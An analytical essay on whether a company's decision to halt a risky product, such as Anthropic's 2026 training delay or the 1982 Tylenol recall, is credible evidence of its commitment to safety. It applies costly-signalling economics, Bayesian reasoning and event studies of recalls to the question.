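# When a company halts a risky product, is that credible evidence of commitment to safety?

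## What counts as a halt, and what it could be evidence of

Companies sometimes stop developing or selling a risky product and give safety as the reason. For example, a pharmacy chain might stop selling cigarettes, or a laboratory might delay training its next AI model. The company may be concerned for the people the product could hurt, but it may also fear lawsuits or have a product that was not ready anyway. The announcement will read much the same in each case, and regulators, customers and investors have to judge the motive from outside the company.

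On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models, announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to make it safer. Its shares, which had begun trading eleven days earlier, closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rise proves little by itself, because a large stock index was adding the company at that day's close and funds that track the index had to buy shares, as *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software commentator's blog Tech Trenches, acknowledges. But it illustrates why a halt is hard to interpret. A halt impresses people because it looks like a sacrifice, but if investors will pay more for a company that halts, then a company with no interest in safety has a reason to halt too.

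### Kinds of halt

A halt is a company's decision to pause training, withhold a release, withdraw a product or discontinue a product line. These decisions differ in what the company gives up and in how much of that outsiders can see.

Anthropic's delay was a pause in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, before the developer refines it for use. Models already on sale stay on sale during such a pause. The company loses time, which hurts it months later if a rival gets ahead in the meantime. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Outsiders see almost nothing of the pause. Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside the company saw the original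 start date or will see the day training begins. The best evidence available to outsiders is Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month there, as NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

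A company that withholds a release has already paid to make the product and now forgoes the sales. Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos for four months in 2026, according to Amodei's account in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). Its rival OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra that September, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Outsiders can see that the product is missing from the market, but they cannot easily tell whether it was fit to sell. The company can also still benefit from a withheld AI model, since its own engineers may go on using it, including to build the next one.

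Press reports conflate these two kinds of halt. On the day of the training delay, Anthropic also said that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026) described that pause in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported the training delay under a headline about release. The headline has some basis, since delaying training does delay release. But keeping a finished model from earning money is a different sacrifice from delaying the creation of one, and anyone estimating what the halt cost the company needs to know which sacrifice it made.

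Restricting access is a partial form of withholding in which the company sells to some customers and refuses others. Amazon did this in 2020 when it stopped police forces from using its facial recognition software. The company keeps its other customers, so the cost depends heavily on how much the refused ones were spending. The refused customers know whether the refusal is real, so outsiders have a source other than the company.

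Withdrawing a product means taking back something that people already own or use. The company loses current revenue, pays for refunds or repairs, and more or less admits that something was wrong, so withdrawals are highly visible. They also tend to follow an injury, a lawsuit or an order from a regulator, which makes it hard to tell how much of the decision was voluntary.

A company that discontinues a whole product line, as the American pharmacy chain CVS did when it ended tobacco sales in 2014, gives up all the future profit from it. Anyone can visit a shop years later to check that the product is still gone. But companies often drop lines for making too little money, and giving up an unprofitable line for the sake of safety costs little.

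The AI cases do poorly in this comparison. If Amodei is right about the race, pauses in training may be among the halts that set a company back most, but they are also about the hardest for outsiders to see.

### Values, danger and future conduct

People usually want to learn from a halt whether the company has a safety commitment, meaning a lasting willingness to give up profit or competitive position to avoid harm to others. A simple model has two types of company, a committed firm that gives weight to harm to others and an indifferent firm that considers only its own profit, including its legal risk. Real companies are more complicated, with staff who disagree and leaders who change their minds, but the two types are enough to reason with.

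A company that is indifferent to safety will still halt a product when doing so serves its interests. It will recall a heater that catches fire if it expects the lawsuits to cost more than the recall, and it will hold back a model that would embarrass it in front of customers. So a halt alone does not rule out indifference. It could be evidence of at least three things.

Companies themselves attribute their halts to their values. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The blogger thezvi quotes this passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and accepts only some of it. In thezvi's view, the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not, and sometimes circumstances force its decision in ways that outsiders cannot easily see. Outsiders may therefore mistake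 a forced choice for a free one.

A halt can also be evidence about the product. The company has run tests that the public has not, so a decision to stop may mean that they went badly. In the days before Anthropic's announcement, rumours circulated in the industry that the company had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, and people understandably connected them to the delay. Nolan reported that Anthropic had not confirmed the rumours and that some experts thought the claims overblown. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay.

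A halt could be evidence of the product's danger or of the company's values, and these two readings compete. The more dangerous the product, the more likely it is that any company would have stopped, if only to stay out of court, and the weaker the halt is as evidence about this company in particular. A company that stresses how alarming its discovery was therefore weakens, perhaps unintentionally, the case that its good character explains the halt. A halt that wasn't prompted by an incident, if the company is telling the truth about that, is better evidence of values and worse evidence of danger.

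A halt could also be evidence of what the company will do the next time safety and profit conflict. Good values today do not guarantee the same choice later, because competition may tighten, the people who made the decision may leave, and the next product may be worth ten times as much. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* gives an example from May 2025. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define the fourth level of its safety scale by the time its models reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections, its current policy set out capability thresholds for the fourth level but lacked the detailed warning-sign tests that the original promise included. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated. The revision may have been sensible, but the original promise still seems a poor guide to what the company would do two years later.

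The prospectus raises a similar doubt. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi took it to mean that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators unilaterally but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. The six-week delay does not refute that reading, because a company can hold back once without making it a policy.

A regulator may care about future conduct more than about the other two. By the time it hears of a halt, the company has already made that decision, and the regulator has to decide how closely to inspect the company from now on and how much to leave to its discretion. Motives matter to those decisions mainly because they help predict behaviour. The regulator can accept mediocre motives in a firm that will reliably stop when it should, but it needs a rule for a sincere firm that will give way under pressure. Amodei himself wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation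 by large tech companies as a complete solution". But when a halt points to a serious danger, the regulator's first job is to find out what the company saw, since rivals may be building the same thing.

### How far a halt should move an estimate

A halt is evidence that a firm is committed to safety rather than indifferent to it if a committed firm is more likely to halt. The strength of this evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a committed firm halts divided by the probability that an indifferent firm halts.

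Suppose that 100 firms face the same decision about similar products, and that 30 of them are committed to safety. Before seeing what a firm does, an observer should put the chance that it is committed at 30%. Suppose also that a committed firm has an 80% chance of halting. It will sometimes continue because it judges the product safe enough or thinks that halting would only hand the market to a worse firm.

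If an indifferent firm halts with probability 0.2, 14 of the 70 indifferent firms halt, along with 24 of the 30 committed ones. The estimated probability that a firm that halts is committed therefore rises from 30% to 24 in 38, or about 63%.

Suppose instead that an indifferent firm halts with probability 0.6, perhaps because the courts have become harsher or halting has become good publicity. The same 24 committed firms halt, but so do 42 indifferent ones, so the estimate rises only to 24 in 66, or about 36%. The committed firms act as they did before, at the same cost, but the observer learns much less from a halt.

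The same sums work in odds, which are quicker for trying out other numbers:

odds after the halt = odds before the halt × likelihood ratio

Before the halt, the odds that the company is committed to safety are 3 to 7, or 30%. A likelihood ratio of 4 (0.8 divided by 0.2) raises the odds to 12 to 7, or 63%. A ratio of 4/3 raises them only to 4 to 7, or 36%. If the product is so dangerous that both types of company are certain to halt, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 30%.

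Going ahead with a product is also evidence about a firm's commitment to safety. In the first case, 62 firms go ahead and only 6 of them are committed, so the estimate for a firm that goes ahead drops to about 10%. In the second case, it drops to about 18%. A halt can raise the estimate only if going ahead would have lowered it, so it is inconsistent to give a company credit for every halt but never mark it down for a launch that a more careful firm would have stopped.

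An observer's prior belief also matters. With a likelihood ratio of 4, an observer who begins at 10% ends at about 31%, and one who begins at 60% ends at about 86%. So a shareholder and one of the protesters who stood outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its listing could agree on how informative the delay was and still disagree about the company.

Repeated halts can be stronger evidence than a single one. Two halts with a ratio of 4 each would raise the estimate from 30% to about 87%, provided that each is separate evidence. If an upcoming share sale prompted both, the second would add little.

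### Four questions to ask of any halt

Nobody can read these probabilities off a press release, but some facts about a halt push them up or down.

A firm indifferent to safety would rather avoid a halt that costs a lot, so accepting one is some evidence that the firm cares about safety. Economists call this a costly signal. The relevant cost is net of whatever the company gained by halting, and outsiders can easily misjudge it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that companies may think about such costs differently from governments.

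**Would a firm indifferent to safety have halted the product too?** It might have, most obviously because of legal risk or because the product couldn't be sold. Reputation is a less obvious motive. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice it was known for, and a firm that cared only about profit would want those recruits just as much. The German investor article *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) says one possible reason for the rise in the shares is the perception that a company that puts safety before speed has a better standing with regulators, though it concedes that this is interpretation, not proof.

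Outsiders often see only the announcement of a halt. If nobody can verify the halt, a company indifferent to safety can announce one and carry on working. The strength of the evidence then depends on how likely such a company would be to announce a halt, which is higher than its likelihood of actually halting. A customer the company has turned away, a securities regulator, or an inspector with access to the company's systems can each check only part of the claim.

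**Did it last?** Amodei said that Anthropic would extend its delay beyond January if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety, and Tech Trenches replied that Anthropic alone decides what "satisfied" means. The length of a halt is only a rough guide, since a company may finish the safety work quickly or may shelve a product for years because nobody wanted it. A better guide is what had changed by the time the company started again.

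## The economics of costly signals, applied to a halt

People tend to judge a halt by how much the company gave up. Economists agree that cost matters, but they add that a halt is credible evidence only if it is a worse bargain for firms that don't care about safety than for firms that do. This idea comes from the study of hiring.

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer can identify able workers when it cannot observe ability before hiring them. In his example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. Anyone can buy education, which teaches nothing useful in the example, but each unit costs the less able group 1 and the abler group 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A less able worker who buys 1.5 units ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so he does better to skip education and earn 1. An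 abler worker ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so he buys it. The employer has then identified both groups correctly and has no reason to change what it pays. Any threshold between 1 and 2 units gives the same result. Below 1 everyone buys the education and above 2 no one does, so the employer learns nothing about ability from it. Economists say that the groups separate when they act differently and pool when they act alike.

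### When an indifferent firm would halt too

A halt costs a company c in lost profit and gains it b from a better reputation, goodwill from regulators and avoided lawsuits. Both types of firm take c and b into account. A committed firm also values preventing the harm at h, the amount of profit it would be willing to give up to prevent it.

An indifferent firm halts if b is at least as large as c. A committed firm halts if b + h is at least as large as c. So the two types act differently only if

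b < c ≤ b + h

The table works this through in millions of dollars.

| Cost of halting (c) | Benefit to any firm (b) | Value of avoided harm to a committed firm (h) | Indifferent firm's gain from halting | Committed firm's gain from halting | Who halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 250 | 200 | −150 | +50 | Only the committed firm |
| 400 | 450 | 200 | +50 | +250 | Both |
| 500 | 250 | 200 | −250 | −50 | Neither |

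In the top row, a halt shows that the firm is committed. In the middle row, the company loses the same $400 million by halting but recovers at least that much, so an observer learns nothing about whether it is committed. In the bottom row, even the committed firm goes ahead because its concern about harm to others has limits, so an observer who took going ahead as proof that a firm was uncommitted would be wrong about this one.

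The range of costs that separates the types is exactly h wide. The more a firm cares about harm to others, the wider this range is and the more ways the firm has to prove that it cares. A firm that cares only a little can hardly distinguish itself from one that doesn't care at all.

Lost revenue is a poor guide to where a company stands in this table. Suppose a company withholds a product and truthfully reports that it gave up $1 billion in sales. Making and supporting the product would have cost $400 million, so the lost profit is $600 million. Some customers wait and buy later, which recovers $200 million of that profit and reduces c to $400 million. If b is $450 million, the company comes out $50 million ahead despite the lost sales.

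Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, states the general rule for signals between governments: the greater the net cost to a dishonest sender, the more credible the signal. The honest sender's cost alone doesn't establish credibility. Judging a halt therefore requires estimating the net cost of the same decision to a company in the same position with no interest in safety. Outsiders can roughly estimate the cost, c, from past sales. Their estimates of the benefit, b, will usually be worse, because much of it consists of things that didn't happen.

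Part of b also depends on what people conclude from the halt. Avoiding lawsuits saves the company money whatever people think of its motives, but a reputation for caring about safety has value only if people believe it. Suppose that $150 million of the $450 million comes from avoided lawsuits. The other $300 million is the value of the reputation when the audience is certain that the company is committed, and this value falls in proportion to the audience's confidence. Suppose also that 30 of 100 firms are committed and halt. If all 70 indifferent firms halted too, the audience would be only 30% confident in any firm that halted, the reputation would be worth $90 million, and an indifferent firm would be paying $400 million for $240 million of benefits. If no indifferent firms halted, the audience would be certain that a firm that halted was committed, and an indifferent firm could gain $50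 million by halting. In equilibrium, 6 of the 70 indifferent firms halt alongside the 30 committed ones. The audience is then 83% confident in a firm that halts, and an indifferent firm does equally well whether it halts or not.

A sceptical audience thus keeps halts informative. If people gave full credit for every halt, all 70 indifferent firms would halt and the credit would usually be undeserved. Investors give some of this automatic credit when they bid up the shares of any company that announces a pause. But scepticism can't help if the whole $450 million benefit comes from avoided lawsuits, because every firm then halts regardless of what anyone believes.

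An audience can also demand a more expensive halt before it is convinced. With b at $450 million and h at $200 million, a halt costing $500 million would separate the types again, as would any higher cost up to $650 million. Demanding more than the minimum is wasteful. Spence made this point about education, where a higher threshold costs abler workers more without sorting people any better. Spence also showed that separation can fail when only certain amounts of the signal are available. If workers could buy only one unit of education or three, one would be too little to set the abler group apart and three would cost them too much. Similarly, a sincere company that can choose only between a two-week delay and abandoning its product may have no halt available that would prove its sincerity.

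Spence's model also has stable outcomes in which all workers get the same education. Employers learn nothing from it, but workers keep getting it because employers would assume that anyone without it was less able. AI companies may be approaching something similar. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a note on a TIME article, describes leading developers increasingly restricting access to their most capable models because of worries about cybersecurity and biological research. If regulators and customers come to expect such restrictions from every leading developer, they will give a company little credit for them and would learn more from one that refused.

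### Sinking costs and tying hands

Spence's workers bear the cost of their signal before the employer decides anything. A company can also commit to a penalty that it will face only if it breaks its word. Political scientists have studied this kind of commitment closely because governments rely on it so much. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, credits the economist Thomas Schelling with proposing in the 1950s that a state can make its commitments more credible by tying its own hands.

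Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes tying hands from sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands by creating a penalty for failing to follow through, typically anger at home over a broken promise. They sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and they do better on average by tying hands, despite the greater risk of war. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, treats sinking costs as signalling, because it reveals what leaders already want, and tying hands as commitment, because it changes what it will be in their interest to do later.

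The difference matters to an honest company because it bears a sunk cost however sincere it is, but pays a penalty for breaking a promise only if it breaks the promise. Yoder argues that governments trying to reassure each other mostly lack signals that cost a sincere sender so little. Their reassuring gestures are costly even to those with good intentions, so some well-meaning governments don't make them and can't be told apart from hostile ones that also stay silent. Halts have the same problem, as the bottom row of the table showed.

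In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) argued that Fearon had described only half of the possible mechanisms. Quek sorted costs by when the sender incurs them and whether they depend on what the sender does next.

| | The sender pays regardless | The amount depends on what the sender does next |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid at the time of the signal** | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| **Paid later** | Installment costs | Tied hands |

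Quek's example of an installment cost is the upkeep of a nuclear base in an allied country. The construction cost is sunk, but the host government can count on the guest to keep paying for guards and maintenance and to keep bearing the risk of accidents. A reducible cost is one that the sender can later offset by doing what it said it would do. A government that builds bomb shelters pays for them immediately, but the shelters would reduce its losses in a war, so its threat to fight becomes more believable.

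CSET adapted these mechanisms to AI, with public commitments to test models as an example of tying hands and spending on test facilities as a sunk cost. Its installment costs include sustained verification of AI systems and accounting for how data centres use their chips. Its reducible costs include investment in interpretable models, which may bring returns later. CSET also lists licensing and registration requirements under sunk costs, but a licence that the law requires of every developer doesn't distinguish one developer from another, though it may restrain them all. CSET's general definition of a costly signal, an action that leaves the sender worse off if it backs down, fits tied hands much better than sunk costs, which the sender loses whether or not it backs down.

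Halts are nearly always mixtures of these mechanisms.

| Kind of halt | What the company pays | Closest mechanism | What it takes to reverse the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing training | Time, lost day by day | Sunk for the days already lost; installment only if something binds the company to continue | An internal decision |
| Withholding a release | Early sales, some of which it can make later | Partly recoverable | A launch, which everybody sees |
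| Restricting access | Sales to the refused customers for as long as the restriction lasts | Installment if a contract or law binds the company | A new contract with a refused customer |
| Withdrawing a product | Refunds, repairs and scrapped stock | Mostly sunk | A relaunch, with new stock |
| Discontinuing a line | Closure costs, then each year's lost profit | Sunk, followed by installments | Little if the company only cleared its shelves; a lot if it sold the factory |

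The money a company spent developing a product is not part of the cost of withholding it, because the company would have spent that money whether or not it later halted. A company that says it is keeping a billion-dollar model off the market has told people what the model cost to make, but not how much it costs to withhold.

Withheld releases also don't fit well into Quek's category of reducible costs. In that category, the sender recovers its money by keeping its word, which gives it a reason to do so. But a company that withholds a product recovers its money mainly by selling the product, which gives it a reason to end the halt. Money spent on safety work during the halt fits better, because the company gets a return on it only by using the results.

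Suppose a company announces an eight-week pause that it can end at any time. The pause costs $50 million a week, so c is again $400 million, with b at $250 million and h at $200 million. If the company has to complete the eight weeks to get any of the benefits, only a committed firm will start. But suppose the company gains b on the day of the announcement, through favourable coverage and a higher share price, and keeps it even if it resumes early. An indifferent firm can then pause for one week, at a cost of $50 million, and still come out $200 million ahead.

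On these numbers, the committed firm also ends the pause early. After the first week it has already collected b, and the remaining seven weeks would cost it $350 million to prevent harm that it values at $200 million. Neither type completes the pause, so observers can't tell from the announcement which type a firm is.

A penalty for ending the pause early changes the result. Suppose a firm that resumes early forfeits the $250 million. After the first week, the committed firm has $450 million at stake and $350 million in remaining costs, so it continues the pause. The indifferent firm would lose $150 million by completing the pause, so it never starts one. Quek similarly concludes that, in general, a sender who can stop paying installments may need to bind itself in some way before anyone will believe it will keep paying.

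If a company can end a pause at any time, the pause commits it only to the extent that ending it would hurt the company, which will happen only if somebody finds out. Outsiders probably won't find out if the pause is in training. The time the company has already lost is still evidence, but only of what it was willing to give up so far.

Some halts both sink costs and tie hands. A company that rents out its computers for the duration of a pause may lose time now and also find it slow and expensive to resume. In the military case, mobilising troops costs money regardless of the outcome and also improves the odds in a war. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, found that bluffing becomes possible again once a model includes both effects. Fearon's result that nobody bluffs is therefore a weak basis for trusting halts that mix the two mechanisms.

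Audiences may not weigh costs as the theory recommends. In 2017, Quek asked 1,707 American adults to judge whether an imaginary country would carry out a threat, and varied the cost of the threat to that country on a scale from 0 to 10. For sunk, installment and tied-hands costs, a cost of 10 made the threat more believable than a cost of 0, but a cost of 2 did not. Reducible costs, which the country could later recover, raised credibility even at 2. The experiment concerned an imaginary border dispute, which is very different from a product launch. But if people respond the same way to companies, small sacrifices that a company expects to recover may earn it more trust than other sacrifices of the same size. That would be reasonable if the company recovers the money by keeping its promise, but a mistake if it does so by resuming sales.

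### What a halt reveals about the product

The model so far has treated b and h as if they had nothing to do with each other, but both grow with the danger of the product. Let D be the harm that the product would be expected to do to other people. Suppose that the courts would make the company pay for 30% of it, that reputation and goodwill are worth a further $100 million, and that a committed firm would give up 40 cents of profit to prevent a dollar of harm, on top of what it saves in court. In millions of dollars, then,

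b = 100 + 0.3D and h = 0.4D

With c still at $400 million, an expected harm of $500 million gives the original figures of $250 million for b and $200 million for h, so only the committed firm halts. If the expected harm is $1.2 billion, b alone is $460 million and both firms halt. If it is $200 million, b and h total only $240 million and neither firm halts. The committed firm halts once the expected harm reaches about $430 million, and the indifferent firm does so at $1 billion.

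A halt over a mild danger is therefore better evidence of values, but observers usually don't know how grave the danger was. Imagine 100 firms again, 30 of them committed, with half of each type holding a product that would do $500 million of harm and half holding one that would do $1.2 billion. All 30 committed firms halt, along with the 35 indifferent firms that have the more dangerous product. Of these 65 firms, 50 have the more dangerous product. A halt therefore raises the chance of grave danger from 50% to 77% and the chance that the firm is committed from 30% to 46%, so an observer who doesn't know the danger should change their view of the product more than their view of the firm.

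Suppose that an inspector examines the product. If the danger was the milder one, the observer can be certain that the firm is committed, because only a committed firm would have halted. If the danger was grave, the estimate falls back to 30%, because every firm would have halted. The inference is less certain in practice, since a company may halt over a mild danger through bad judgement, or use the danger as an excuse for a product that was running late. But a company that wants credit for halting early still has good reason to let an outsider measure the danger.

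In most consumer goods, danger is simply a defect, as when a heater catches fire. But an AI model that can find security flaws experts have missed is dangerous for the same reason it is valuable, so a company that announces it is withholding such a model also advertises how good the model is. With the original figures, $150 million worth of publicity would make halting break even for a firm indifferent to safety.

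The advertisement is also hard to check. Outsiders generally can't test a withheld model, so a developer with a mediocre model could make the same announcement to impress investors. It couldn't do this for long, because customers would eventually expect to see the product, but a few months might be enough to raise money.

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, observes that the same signal can mean different things to workers, competitors, consumers and regulators. An announcement that reassures a regulator may excite an investor. Rosenstock also warns against equating what people learn from a signal with what its sender intended. A company can benefit from the publicity of a halt even if that wasn't why it halted. Under the model, a halt that happens to be profitable is weak evidence of commitment to safety, even if the company never thought about the profit.

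A company can reduce this problem by choosing how it discloses the danger. According to CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, policymakers have to decide whether to reveal a capability, how to reveal it, and through which channels. Companies face the same choices. If a company briefs a regulator in private, it gets less publicity than if it publishes a list of its model's feats, so its halt is harder to explain as marketing. But the public must then rely on the regulator's account.

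### Halting to keep a law away

A company may also halt a product to persuade legislators that they needn't act. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett worked out this logic for companies that cut pollution voluntarily. Campaigning for a law takes time and money, and people do it only if the problem seems bad enough. If companies fix part of the problem themselves, the rest may not be worth a campaign, and the companies avoid a law that would have cost them more than the voluntary effort.

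Suppose a new law would cost a company $1 billion and has a 40% chance of passing if the company goes ahead with a risky product, but a 20% chance if it halts. Halting then reduces the law's expected cost to the company by $200 million. This raises b from the original $250 million to $450 million, which is enough to make a firm indifferent to safety halt.

This motive should be strongest in companies with a large market share. Averting a law benefits the whole industry, so a small company would rather leave the halting to others. A market leader has more to lose from the law, and its conduct is more likely to determine whether legislators act. A trade association can prevent free-riding by getting its members to halt together, in which case the fact that every company halted is not evidence that any of them is committed to safety.

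The public may still be better off, because a voluntary halt can take effect sooner than a law and avoid a political fight. But if legislators drop a bill because a company has paused, the company can later reverse its decision, whereas the law would have bound it.

What a company asks of legislators during a halt can help show why it halted. If it presses for a law that would make its own halt compulsory, it is unlikely to be halting to prevent that law. It might still want to burden smaller rivals with the cost of compliance, so its support for the law is evidence against one selfish motive but doesn't establish a good one. Amodei's remark that nobody should treat self-regulation as a complete solution is some evidence of this kind, though a remark takes little effort. Spending money to lobby for a particular bill that other companies oppose would be better evidence.

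### Good behaviour until the stakes are highest

Spence deliberately studied people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. But when a company releases one product after another, a halt this year affects how people treat it next year. Even a firm indifferent to safety may therefore be willing to halt a product for the sake of its reputation.

David Kreps and Robert Wilson built a classic model of this behaviour in 1982. In a similar example, a firm indifferent to safety decides once a year for three years whether to halt a product. Halting costs it $100 million in each of the first two years and $1 billion in the third, when it has a breakthrough product. As long as it has always halted, observers think it may be committed to safety, and their trust brings it $150 million the following year through lighter inspection, easier recruitment and loyal customers.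 If it ever goes ahead, it loses that trust for good.

In each of the first two years, halting costs the firm $100 million and protects at least $150 million, so it halts. In the third year, halting would cost $1 billion to protect $150 million, so it goes ahead. Until then its record matches that of a committed firm, so an observer who began with a 30% estimate that the firm was committed should still be at 30% after two halts.

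In Kreps and Wilson's model, even without a breakthrough product, the imitator becomes more likely to stop imitating as the end of the game approaches, because a reputation is worth less when fewer rounds remain. A company is in much the same position if it is running out of money, or if it expects to be so far ahead that it no longer needs anyone's trust.

Yoder makes a similar argument about rising powers. A state that cooperates while others can punish it may behave differently once it has outgrown them, so its cooperation today is a poor guide to its intentions. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply the point to AI. They ask how the United States could convince rival governments that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, and find two obstacles. First, the incentives that restrain a government now may seem trivial compared with what it could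 gain from such a system, so an aggressive government could feign restraint and then break its word once it had the advantage. Second, a sincere government may not stay sincere, because its personnel can change and power may change the people who hold it.

The parallel with companies is loose, since a regulator can fine a company but nobody can fine a superpower. But a company's leaders and incentives can change too, so one halt that cost it more than any before is stronger evidence than a long run of halts that cost little. Even that halt shows only what the company would give up when that much is at stake.

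### Whether the motive has to be known

In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, written before the American election of November 2024, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage describes what outsiders would need to know before they could reasonably stop worrying about a developer. They would need high confidence that the developer is not about to cause a catastrophe by accident, help someone else cause one, or let thieves steal its technology and cause one. They would also need high confidence that its reports about risks and about the uses of its systems are complete and accurate, that it has no plans to harm others on purpose, and that they would see signs early enough to respond if that changed.

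A halt meets few of these demands. It may prevent one accident with one product, but a company can pause a training run while its security is lax and it withholds its worst test results. Brundage thinks developers find it inherently hard to supply the missing evidence, because AI has so many uses and because the evidence may expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses. He is encouraged by nuclear and chemical weapons inspections, in which governments learned to check each other's claims while protecting some of their secrets. He also thinks solving the problem would help more than one company, because developers who can see that their rivals are being careful have less reason to cut corners.

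Rosenstock adds that a company's statement of its ethical commitments can signal ethical intent only if the companies that make such statements reliably behave ethically. So the useful evidence is how companies behave after they announce halts, which an observer can study without first deciding what the companies meant.

A more radical reply is that the motive may not matter much. Patell and Guest distinguish between convincing others of one's good intentions and changing one's own options so that bad intentions would achieve little. They call the strongest measures of the second kind foreclosure guarantees, which make the feared action difficult or impossible. A company might do something comparable by giving an outside body control over whether a finished model can run, and the regulator would then care less whether the company was sincere.

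They also argue that reassurance can be useful without being complete or permanent. Rival governments are unsure whether AI could provide a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on course to gain one, and whether it would use that advantage against them. Modest reassurance might be enough to prevent a war, and it might need to last only until circumstances changed. The same reasoning supports taking some halts at face value. If a company withholds a model that is good at breaking into software, and software makers use the following months to repair their products, the repairs are just as useful even if the company was only worried about lawsuits.

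The reply is persuasive about harm that a halt has already prevented, but less persuasive about the future. In the case where b was $450 million and c was $400 million, both types halted. If b falls to $300 million because publicity fades or the courts become more lenient, the indifferent firm will go ahead. The committed firm will still halt, because b and h together come to $500 million, still more than c. While b was high, a regulator did not need to know which type of firm it was dealing with, and could not have learned this from the halts. A regulator that has relied on the company's incentives has to notice when they change, for instance when a court limits what injured customers can claim.

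## Consumer products: recalls and the end of tobacco sales at CVS

Companies have pulled consumer goods from sale for decades, so researchers can compare what observers inferred from a halt with what happened afterwards. They have tracked share prices after hundreds of recalls, though the most famous recall is not typical. They also measured how much people smoked after CVS stopped selling tobacco.

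### The Tylenol recall

In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules that someone had laced with cyanide, apparently after the bottles left the factory. Tylenol was America's leading painkiller, made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary McNeil. Johnson & Johnson first recalled the affected batches, then recalled Tylenol capsules nationwide on 5 October, after contaminated capsules also turned up in California. The nationwide recall covered about 31 million bottles with a retail value of more than $100 million.

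Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from around 35% to around 8%. The company brought the capsules back within weeks in tamper-resistant packaging, and within a year the brand had regained most of its lost share. Business schools still teach the case as proof that putting customers first is profitable.

If the recall did pay, a firm indifferent to safety had good reason to do the same. The $100 million also overstates the sacrifice, because few people wanted to buy the bottles by then. The economist Mark Mitchell later estimated that the episode cost Johnson & Johnson's shareholders $1.24 billion, but most of that was damage from the poisonings, which the company would have suffered with or without a recall. The company apparently went further than the authorities wanted, which does count in its favour. Its chief executive, James Burke, said that federal officials had advised against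 a national recall.

The recall is even weaker evidence of how a company behaves when its own product is at fault. Because an outsider had poisoned the capsules, Johnson & Johnson could recall them without admitting to a mistake, and the public saw the company as a fellow victim. A company that recalls a product because of its own bad design gives evidence to the people suing it and embarrasses the managers who approved the design.

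McNeil faced that situation in 2009, when some packets of its painkiller Motrin contained pills that might not dissolve properly. It hired contractors to pose as ordinary shoppers and buy up the packets, and announced a recall only later. The danger was far smaller than that from the cyanide in 1982, and the managers from that time had long since left. But anyone who used the Tylenol recall to predict McNeil's conduct would have wrongly expected a prompt public announcement.

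### How investors react to recalls

Economists usually measure the cost of a recall with an event study. They estimate how much a company's shares would have moved without the news, based on the market's movement, and subtract that from the actual change. The difference is called the abnormal return. If a company worth $10 billion falls by 2% on a day when its shares would normally have risen by 1%, the abnormal return is −3%, or a loss of $300 million.

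In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) applied this method to recalls of drugs and cars, including 63 car recalls between 1975 and 1981. They estimated that shareholders lost about twelve times the direct cost of a recall. Competitors' shares fell too, which suggests that investors were learning about more than the company that issued the recall. If they had learned only that one carmaker was unreliable, its rivals should have gained.

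The car results may not be sound. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) corrected problems in the data and found little evidence that recalls hurt the shareholders of the carmaker or its rivals. Reputation still seems to be valuable to manufacturers. Jovanovic (2021), in *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, estimates that it accounts for 8.3% of a firm's value. Even a firm with no concern for its customers would spend a lot to protect that.

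In 2009, the marketing researchers Yubo Chen, Shankar Ganesan and Yong Liu published a study of 153 consumer product recalls from 1996 to 2007. They called a recall proactive if the company acted before anyone reported harm, and passive if it waited. Shares of companies that acted early did worse than shares of those that waited. The researchers' explanation was that investors took a proactive recall as a sign of a defect so serious that the company had no choice.

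The fall in the share price shows how dangerous investors feared the product was, and they may be wrong. If the defect was mild, the company took a loss that an indifferent firm would have avoided by waiting, so its recall is good evidence of commitment, as in the payoff model.

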